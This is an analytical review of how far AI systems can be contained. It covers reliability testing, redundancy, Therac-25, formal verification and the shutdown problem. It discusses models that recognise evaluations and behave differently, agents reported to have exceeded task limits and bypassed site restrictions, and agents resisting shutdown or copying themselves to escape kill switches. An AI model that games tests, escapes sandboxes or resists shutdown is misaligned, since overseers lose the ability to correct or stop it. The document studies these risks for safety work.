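Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after about 20 years and thought their basic message still held. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but it was uncertain whether the simulator was accurate and whether the test results were judged correctly. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in 10⁹ demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B plant two decades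 earlier. They also complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false, which would be useful to know before relying on proof instead of testing.

Ladkin (2005) advised giving up claims of extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, answered the general pessimism with a meaningful case in which reliability could be measured, though he doubted that this would always be practical. Littlewood and Strigini deny ever setting a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They say the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. That seems right, since a gate with a few lines of code shouldn't have the same limit as a language model with billions of parameters.

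### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Redundancy seems to make much of this testing unnecessary. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the machine follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, at least two fail on the same run about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run a second, the system fails about once in 10⁸ hours, and each version needs only a few million test runs.

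Butler and Finelli show how much this depends on independence. Without it, the same three versions could have a combined failure rate anywhere from zero to about one in 100 per hour. Testing for independence doesn't work because the joint failures that matter are so rare. If each version failed once in 10⁵ hours and pairs failed together once in 10⁷ hours, a tester who watched for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. The tester might then assume independence and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

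John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in 1986, using programs that failed often enough to measure. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000. If the versions had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have failed together on about 170 inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including a couple on which eight versions failed. They could reject independence with great statistical confidence.

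The students didn't need to copy from one another for this to happen, because some inputs are simply harder than others. Imagine that one input in 100 is tricky, and that each program fails on a tenth of the tricky inputs and on none of the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Independence would predict that two given programs fail together once in a million, but the real figure is

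1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,

a hundred times worse.

Redundancy still helps in this example, since two programs together fail a tenth as often as one. Later experiments also found that separately written versions improve reliability, though by much less than they would if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson's result also doesn't show that barriers of different kinds, such as a password check and a locked door, must fail together as often as 27 solutions to the same exercise.

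Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby later found a better way to combine two layers, provided that one of them is simple enough to be perfect. If a tested barrier fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the second barrier contains any fault, the pair fails at most about once in a million demands. The calculation doesn't require the barriers to fail independently, because a perfect barrier never fails, however hard the input. This is a good argument for putting a proved barrier next to a tested one, although doubts about the two can still be linked, for instance if both rest on the same mistaken specification.

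AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how AI companies often use one AI model to monitor another. If both models come from the same company and learned from similar data, they are likely to struggle with the same inputs, so multiplying their failure rates would probably underestimate how often both fail at once.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, shows what can happen when software replaces a physical interlock. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or with X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. A turntable had to move the right equipment into the path of the beam. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that stopped the beam if the turntable was in the wrong position. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, relied on software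 to do this. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died.

Leveson and Clark Turner described the causes in a 1993 investigation. One bug appeared only when an operator chose the wrong type of beam and corrected the mistake within about eight seconds, so slow typists never saw it. Another bug made the software skip its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could only go up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and an overdose could follow if the operator pressed a button at exactly that moment.

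The older Therac-20 contained a similar bug but hurt nobody, because its hardware stopped the beam. The software's good record was partly due to this hardware, which AECL removed in the Therac-25.

In its safety analysis, AECL had estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without explaining where the number came from. After an early accident, the company changed a switch it suspected and announced that the machine was at least five orders of magnitude safer, but more overdoses followed. Supporters of layered barriers can fairly cite this case, since the old interlocks worked and AECL eventually added hardware protection again.

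### A system that recognises the test

An AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case the rule of three gives no bound on its failure rate in real use.

Even software much simpler than an AI can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road with instruments in the cars. Repeating the official test would not have revealed it, because the software would have turned the controls fully on each time.

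In an AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model that considers this may not believe it, or may believe it and behave no differently. But suppose a system always behaved well when it suspected a test, and suspected one 96% of the time. Out of 3,000 clean tests, only about 120 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The rule of three would give a bound of 3/120, or one in 40, instead of one in 1,000. If the system recognised every test, no number of clean tests would give a bound on how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

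The danger comes from a system that can tell tests from real use, because one that suspected a test even in real use might behave well there too. Testers could make tests more realistic, but a more capable system will probably also be better at noticing how they differ from real use.

A better answer from defenders of containment is to test the barrier instead of the AI's good behaviour. A red team can attack the barrier directly, or instruct a model to attack it, so it no longer matters whether the model knows about the test. The result still depends on the attackers being as capable as the system they stand in for, and a model could hold back to make the barrier look strong. Results from attacks on current safeguards are mixed. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general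 way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but that they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

Keepers can also watch the system in real use, much as the researchers did with the diesel cars. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, so nobody can yet reliably estimate how often this layer fails. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

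### Learning from incidents

AI developers and testers have started to publish incident reports, as the aviation industry does. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had gone beyond what their task allowed during a cybersecurity test and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. By October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

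That month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, with minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company stopped giving Claude live web access in internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic tripwire. When it detects a model trying to break out of a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

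These responses are sensible and resemble the way flying became safer. But people could learn from plane crashes because each one left the rest of the world intact. A containment failure that threatened humanity's existence might leave nobody to correct the mistake.

Supporters of the empirical view reply that minor failures usually come before major ones, and that keepers who take the minor ones seriously can act in time. The Therac-25 fits this pattern, since hospitals had several warnings before the last overdose. A capable system with a reason to escape might not give such warnings, because it could avoid small violations that its keepers might notice and wait for a good chance to escape.

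## Whether a kill switch still works when the system has a reason to resist

MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays board games and video games, is easy to switch off. It has no information about an off switch and no way of reaching one, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* contrasts MuZero with an agent that knows people could switch it off and is able to interfere. Whether that agent stops also depends on what it wants, or at least acts as if it wants.

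Many goals seem to give an agent a reason to keep people away from its kill switch. Some researchers have looked for goals that don't, with partial success. Others would put the switch where the agent can't reach it.

### The chess robot

In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Steve Omohundro imagined a capable robot whose only goal is to play chess. Because it can't play chess when switched off, it would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, and it would also break into other machines and copy itself. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

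Omohundro's chess robot doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it values survival only as a means to playing more chess. Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot sent for coffee, which can't fetch it if it's switched off. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* recounts the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that machines need not care about survival because they never went through natural selection, but a robot could have either of these reasons to survive without natural selection.

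Bostrom gave a general version of this argument in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because they would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. He noted that a software agent need not preserve any particular machine, since a copy with the same goal would do just as well.

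The argument doesn't apply to every agent. An agent whose task ends at five o'clock loses nothing if people switch it off at six. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) also objects that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help the agent reach its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI may also have several goals, and some of them may give it reasons not to resist.

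In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asked what a superintelligence would probably do if its desires were picked at random. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each over the other. Random desires do bias the system towards keeping those desires unchanged and having more choices later, but Gallow found no general bias towards survival.

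Goals that give a system a reason to avoid interruption may be common in practice, even if they are a minority of all possible goals, because developers don't pick goals at random. They train systems to finish tasks, and customers pay for systems that can finish long ones. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews experiments in which some leading models resisted shutdown, though clearer instructions reduced or eliminated the resistance.

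### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when a machine would choose not to disable its off switch. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately and bypass the human, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0.

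Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 0.7 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.3 chance of being worth −10, and that the human knows which it is. The two main options are worth:

If a system's action has a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 10, acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Waiting for an error-free human, who would allow the good action and stop the bad one, has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

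The robot does better by waiting because the human stops the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

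0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e,

which is more than 4 only while e is below 0.3. The limit is 0.3 because the robot's own best guess, that it should act, is wrong 30% of the time. It defers only to a human who is wrong less often than that. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting pays if the human's error rate is below |
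|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 − 10e | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |
| 99.99% | 9.998 | 9.999 − 10e | 0.01% |

A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a robot that was confident and mistaken would also stop an adult from switching it off.

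They also give a formula for cases where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π be the probability that the human allows the action, which depends on its true value, and let π′ be the rate at which π rises with that value. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C),

where E[π′] is the average of π′ and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, as if struck by lightning. The first term is the value of the human's judgement. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the true value of the action.

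Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't pick useful actions to propose. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn more about the human's preferences, and then decide for itself. By then it would have moved down a row or two in the table and would tolerate fewer human mistakes.

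The assumption that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human matters even more. The human's decision is useful to such a robot because it gives the robot information about the human's preferences. Omohundro's chess robot would have no use for that information, because its goal is to play chess regardless of what the human prefers. So the game shows how a machine with roughly the right goal could accept correction, but it doesn't cover machines with the wrong goal, which are the ones people most need to be able to switch off.

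*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original game to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human's rationality is limited, and the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a human and an AI know different things, the AI sometimes avoids shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, an AI that has read a whole maintenance log may know that an odd-looking action is safe, while a person with less information would reasonably stop it. Allowing limited communication between the two can make the AI defer even less often. This is a serious problem for containment, because the people overseeing a very capable system will usually know less than it does about what it is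 doing.

### Indifference and interruptions

Nate Soares and colleagues described the wider problem in 2015 under the name corrigibility. A corrigible system does its job but shuts down when people ask. It doesn't stop them from pressing the shutdown button or press the button itself, and it builds only successors that also obey the button.

One of their ideas was to make the system indifferent to shutdown. Suppose continuing to run is worth 4 to the system. If shutdown is worth 3, the system gains by blocking the button, and if shutdown is worth 5, it gains by pressing the button itself. Designers could add a correction that always makes the two values equal. The system would then have no reason to tamper with the button, but also no reason to protect or repair it, and a small error in the correction would bring back one of the two bad incentives. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues,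 this approach at best produced a robot that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied the separate problem of what a system learns from interruptions. If people stop a warehouse robot whenever it approaches the loading bay, it might learn to avoid the loading bay, or to avoid people. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods don't have this problem, as long as the interruptions aren't too frequent. These "off-policy" methods can learn the best course of action from experience gathered while doing something else, so the robot learns the same behaviour as if nobody had interrupted it.

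This property, called safe interruptibility, is useful during training because it prevents interruptions from distorting what the system learns. But a system that can plan might still work out that the switch could stop it from achieving its goals.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Three theorems show why this combination is hard to achieve.

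The first theorem shows that an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers the outcome in which it is pressed will try to cause it. The proof needs six conditions, most of them mild, such as that the agent thinks one step ahead and prefers a better chance of a better outcome. The most questionable condition is that the agent cares only about what happens, not about whether it tampered with the button to get there.

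The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. For example, an agent that discovers facts might run for a short or a long time and find between zero and five facts in either case. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the running time is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent considers a short run with three facts as good as a long run with two, it must consider a short run with four facts better than that long run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run. That allows at most six ties, so in at least 30 pairs the agent cares about when people switch it off.

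The third theorem shows that any agent willing to give up a little now for more later will sometimes accept a loss now to control the button later, and the more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it will accept. Patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful, so designers face a trade-off between making the agent useful and keeping it from trying to control the button.

Thornley uses the theorems to identify what designers would have to change. The second theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone who can't choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician may still be unable to choose if the law firm offers another £100 a year, whereas someone who was exactly indifferent would now take the law job. Thornley proposes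 agents whose preferences between short and long runs are incomplete in this way. They would prefer more facts to fewer for any given running time but have no preference about how long they run.

Thorstad reports that in 2026 Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way on small grids where the agents collected coins. They learned to choose more or less at random between short and long games and to play close to optimally in each.

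Thorstad objects that an agent that picks at random between short and long games earns less. If a short game yields one coin and a long one yields ten, it gets 5.5 on average, while an ordinary agent gets ten. He compares such an agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, jailed or not, he'd be better off not having paid, and ignores that paying affects whether he goes to jail. This loss would matter less in jobs where the operators set the running time and the agent has no legitimate influence over it.

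He also thinks the first theorem leaves out the effect of being asked to stop. His dog prefers eating what it finds on the pavement to leaving it, but drops it when he asks. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, especially since the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. This works if the agent cares about what people want. Thornley replies that nobody could be confident they had trained an agent to dislike tampering strongly and generally enough. Neither position follows from the theorem, because the disagreement is about what training can achieve.

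Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár had tried to settle that question mathematically in 2023. They assumed that a trained system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. For each such goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, there is another that fits the training equally well and differs only in swapping the value of being off with the value of some state the system could keep returning to. This second goal favours staying on if the system gives enough weight to the future. When there are many such states, most of the possible goals therefore favour staying on. Thorstad rejects the starting assumption, with some justification, because systems do carry lessons over to new cases. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

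### Obedience ranked above everything else

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) first shows that no single reward function makes an agent corrigible throughout a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can shut down for a reward of 0, tamper with its reward so that it stays very high forever, or enter catastrophic states that its reward function mistakenly scores as slightly positive.

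Nayebi therefore splits the reward into five scores. The first is +1 if the agent waits for the human's decision and −1 if it doesn't. The second falls below zero if the agent's action changes whether the off switch will work. The third is +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true and −1 otherwise. The fourth falls as low as −1 if the agent closes off future options. Only the fifth concerns the task, and it lies between −B and B. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ chosen so that obedience always wins. One condition on the weights is equivalent to

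2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅.

The left side is what the agent loses by not waiting, and the right side is the most it could gain from the third, fourth and fifth scores together. The agent can't gain on the second score by disobeying, because waiting leaves the switch as it was. If the task reward lies between −10 and 10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are just enough. The agent then loses 86 by disobeying and gains at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85.

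This agent values obedience for its own sake, so it waits for the human no matter how confident it is or how often the human errs. That removes the off-switch game's limit of 0.3, but it also removes the sensible exception, so a car built this way would defer even to a toddler.

Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent isn't necessarily beneficial. The theorem guaranteeing that people are better off on average assumes that a vigilant human always presses the button when shutdown is the better choice given what the human knows, and that shutdown does no harm on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also needed a competent human, but to ensure that the robot would wait for the human's decision.

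A real system would have to learn the five scores and would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi's bound on the chance of failure rises only in proportion to the error, but this means the largest error in any situation that could arise. Tests on a sample of situations can't establish how large that is, particularly if a capable system could look for the situation where the learned scores are most wrong. If an attacker can rewrite the agent, no algorithm can decide in general whether the new version will stay corrigible, for the same reason that no algorithm solves the halting problem. However, Nayebi shows that checking is feasible over a limited number of steps.

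### Making shutdown the goal

Since many goals give a system a reason to avoid shutdown, designers could make shutdown the goal. In 2016 Jarryd Martin and colleagues described an agent whose rewards are zero in a "death" state and negative everywhere else, so it goes there as directly as it can. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful.

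Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests building a system whose first goal is to shut itself down quickly and without side effects, and whose second, if it fails at the first, is to help people. The developers put it inside two nested sandboxes. The outer sandbox is as strong as they can make it, and the inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple, reliable shutdown button just outside it. A system of modest ability can't get out of the inner sandbox, so it helps people instead. A dangerous one gets out and uses the button to switch itself off. This system would be trying to set off its tripwire, unlike the systems Bostrom's tripwires have to catch, which may be trying to avoid them.

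The system has to be able to open the inner sandbox using any ability that would worry the developers. If they fear unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public website that opens the sandbox after a single visit, and tell the system about the site. If they fear manipulation, they can let the system open the sandbox by solving puzzles about what people are thinking, and make those puzzles easier than manipulating anyone.

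Conitzer sets out an informal theorem, according to which developers who follow the plan will never create a dangerous AI. It rests on four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test a system between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That system will immediately leave the sandbox and press the button.
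- The developers will then stop building stronger systems.

Suppose ability is a single number, danger starts at 10, and the inner sandbox opens at 7. Developers who test systems at levels 5, 8 and 11 will see the second one switch itself off, and they'll never build the third. If they jump from 6 to 11, they get no warning. If they respond to the shutdown at level 8 by strengthening the inner sandbox until it opens only at 9, the level 8 system will keep running, and the next one, at level 11, will be dangerous.

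Conitzer concedes that these assumptions are strong and says the theorem is meant to show how hard a foolproof set-up would be to build. The first assumption requires developers to anticipate every dangerous ability. The third requires the system to pursue exactly the goal they intended, but it might delay its shutdown to finish other work or choose a destructive way to shut down. The fourth may be the least realistic, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox.

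The proposal is still useful as an addition to other safeguards, but it would be a mistake to rely on it alone. Designers can make the second goal as safe as they know how and keep the shutdown goal as a backup.

### Pulling the plug on many machines

Cutting the power stops a single computer, whatever the goals of the program running on it. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who argues that a superintelligence could avoid this by moving its code through the network to a machine that nobody will switch off.

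A kill switch is less likely to work when a system has many copies, because it has to stop every copy, whereas only one of several layered barriers has to hold. If people have a 99% chance of stopping each copy, independently of the others, they have only a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 copies (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 1,000 copies, the chance of stopping them all is about one in 23,000, and any copy that survives could make more.

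An AI system can have copies running in many places without having escaped. Large online services run on many machines in several places so that no single fault can stop them, which also makes them harder to stop on purpose. A company can still switch off a model that runs only in its own data centres, but if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who downloaded them can keep running it.

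People who can't reach the machine might still try to stop the agent with a message, for instance on a web page it reads. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) found in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* that such messages work only some of the time, depending heavily on the model, and that they also stop harmless agents. Such a message is hardly a kill switch in the ordinary sense, because the agent has to comply.

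Even if the switch works, people may not want to use it. Conitzer describes a system that works well for years, until people depend on it so much that shutting it down would itself be a disaster. He suggests they might go back to an earlier model, if the damage from the shutdown isn't too immediate. A hospital that had replaced its night staff with the system might not have time for that. The people authorized to press the button are another weak point, because an AI could bribe or kill them.

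### What laws and promises ask for

Lee and colleagues say three policies call for a way to halt AI while it is running: the European Union's AI Act, California's bill SB 1047 and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. The policies' provisions are rather different.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that a human overseer can bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its use, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, rather than on how capable it is. The requirement suits software that makes mistakes, but it doesn't address the possibility that a system might resist being stopped.

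California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to fully shut them down, but only the copies they controlled. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that point. This is a voluntary promise to stop a project, although news reports called it a kill switch. It doesn't require a device to stop a running system, but a company that kept the promise might never need one.

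### A switch that doesn't need the system's consent

The theorems about corrigibility apply to agents that can interfere with their own shutdown. Some supporters of hardware switches would remove that ability, so that even a very capable system, like MuZero, could not interfere. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers already think this way about emergency-stop buttons and reactor control rods, where the ability to stop a process is built into its surroundings rather than the process itself.

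*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* takes this idea furthest. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy accept that a single kill switch in the AI's own software isn't enough, because the AI could deactivate it or run a copy of itself elsewhere. They want every device to have separate security hardware, which they call a "watchdog", so that people could remove a rogue AI from all of them. They also propose dead man's switches to guard against bribery and murder. These go off automatically if someone tampers with them or nobody is left to operate them.

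They also hope that the threat would deter a superintelligence from attacking people. To make shutdown less final, they would let AI systems keep backups in a protected store, from which people could later revive them. This would weaken the motive to resist for a system that expected people to honour the arrangement. A system that didn't trust people to do so might disable the switches before anyone could use them.

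The simplest version of this reply is sound. A relay that cuts the power to one data centre, with no network connection and no software that the AI can change, works regardless of the AI's goals. The worldwide version is much less plausible. It would need new components in billions of devices, and people would have to find and destroy the older machines that couldn't take them. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy say their plan needs unbreakable encryption, yet they assume that a superintelligence could steal any key. They propose keeping the keys in separate hardware too, so the plan depends on that hardware having no flaw the AI can reach. Wittkotter works for a company in this field, ASI Safety Lab, which is another reason to want independent tests of the idea.

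A separate switch also leaves open who decides to use it. The AI may not be able to touch the relay, but it can still talk to the people in charge of the relay, and they may depend on the AI for most of what they know about its behaviour. The expiring tokens that Tegmark and Omohundro propose help because the system stops unless somebody renews its permission. An AI that wanted to keep running would have to persuade people again and again. But if the token issuer went offline by accident, the hospital's system would stop too, and after a few such outages the hospital would probably ask for longer-lasting tokens.

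## Whether a proof about a program holds for the machine that runs it

Engineers can prove that a program never sets a pump's speed above 100. But the proof covers only a mathematical description of the program, not the physical computer and pump. If a wire comes loose or the description is wrong, the pump may run at 150 even though the proof is valid.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on proof to contain an AI system, and especially for Kornai, who turned to proof because he thought physical devices were too unreliable.

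### Two attacks on program verification

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was "bound to fail" because nobody would scrutinise proofs about programs the way mathematicians scrutinise each other's work. A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues, who look for mistakes, restate it in their own terms and use the theorem elsewhere. Errors survive even this scrutiny. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. When American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, neither group could find the other's mistake. Hardly anyone reads proofs about software because they are so long and dull, which means people have to accept them on faith or not at all.

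Many readers were delighted, judging by the letters in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, couldn't recall one program for which a proof would have been useful, because the expensive mistakes were in the specifications. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, pointed out that a specification precise enough for a computer to check is a kind of program and can contain the same sorts of mistakes.

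The computer scientist Leslie Lamport disagreed. He compared programmers who could only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could only test a theorem on a few diagrams. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he complained that De Millo and colleagues had contrasted sensible engineering with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a deeper objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that logic can establish what follows from a description of a computer, but only observation can show whether a particular computer fits it, and observation never gives certainty. Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter that he had misrepresented what verification was for. They had a point, since few experts thought a proof could stop a chip from overheating. But Fetzer's distinction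 is correct, and people selling verified products have sometimes blurred it. In the 1980s British defence researchers designed a microprocessor called Viper, which its promoters advertised as proved correct. A company that had licensed the chip sued the Ministry of Defence over this claim, but went out of business before the case came to court.

### Gamma rays and Kornai's target

Kornai concedes that an AGI can never protect itself completely, because a large enough burst of gamma rays can always reset some part of its memory. This undermines his argument. If locks are unacceptable because no physical device can achieve one error in 10⁶⁴ operations, then any computer that has to store a moral theorem and act on it is unacceptable for the same reason.

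If a gigahertz processor had been running since the Big Bang, at Kornai's figure of 10¹⁷ operations a year, and radiation had corrupted only one operation, its error rate would be about one in 10²⁷. That is still 37 orders of magnitude short of his target.

Kornai could reply that some theorems hold for a machine whatever happens to its memory. For example, no flipped bit will let a machine square the circle with ruler and compass. But a machine can break a moral principle, because the principle restrains it only if it works out the conclusion, remembers it and acts on it, and all of these steps depend on hardware.

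A better reply is to drop the figure of 10⁶⁴ and separate random faults from design flaws. Stray particles strike more or less at random, so engineers can measure how often they cause errors, store extra bits to repair the damage, or run three processors and follow the majority. These measures don't help with a design flaw, because all three processors run the same faulty program, and an AI that finds the flaw can exploit it at any time. Proof works well against design flaws and redundancy against random faults, so using both could be much safer than using either alone.

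An attacker can cause some physical faults on purpose, so the separation isn't perfect. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could repeatedly read rows of a memory chip and so flip bits in neighbouring rows it had no permission to access. Others soon used this technique, known as Rowhammer, to take control of a computer. A proof about which memory the program may change wouldn't have prevented this, because such proofs normally assume that memory keeps its contents until a program writes to it.

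### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system core that withstood expert attacks in DARPA's vehicles, list their assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. According to this list, the proof covers the C code and, on some processors, the machine code that the compiler produces from it. It doesn't cover about 340 lines of assembly code (in the version for ARM chips) or about 1,200 lines of startup code.

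The proof also assumes that the processor works as described, that nobody has tampered with it, and that no other device overwrites the system's memory. Many network cards and disk controllers write directly to memory, so someone has to verify their drivers separately. One part of the proof concerns how the system uses memory while it runs. The developers worked out the conditions this part requires themselves, and they admit that users have to trust them not to have missed any.

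The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can travel. This assumption is known to be false because the model leaves out timing, so Lampson's confined program could still send messages by varying its speed.

This list is useful because someone deciding whether to trust seL4 can concentrate on about 1,500 lines of code and some specific questions about hardware, which is far less work than inspecting the whole system. The list doesn't cover everything, though. The seL4 paper also warns that users may expect the system to have properties that nobody has yet stated and proved.

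### Bugs at the edges of proved code

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. Most of it has been proved to preserve the meaning of the programs it translates. In 2011 researchers tested 11 compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, according to *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017).

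One test program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the code CompCert generated wrongly returned false. This bug and five like it were in the compiler's front end, which had not been proved correct. In another case, CompCert put the number 44,432 into part of a machine instruction that was too small to hold it. The proof's description of the processor had omitted the size limit. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction.

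The researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found none of the errors in its proved core that they had found in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer responded to the bugs in the front end by extending the proof to cover more of it.

Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which must keep copies of the same data consistent across several computers even if messages are lost or a computer crashes. They found 16 bugs.

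| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that handles the network and disks | 11 | A server assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the program searching for a proof had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A server could carry out the same request twice and still meet its specification |
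| Proved protocols | 0 | None, after more than eight months of searching |

One year of bug reports for four unverified systems, by contrast, included 12 protocol bugs. Those systems were much larger and had many more users, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still impressive. A bug in proved code survives only if a second, matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it.

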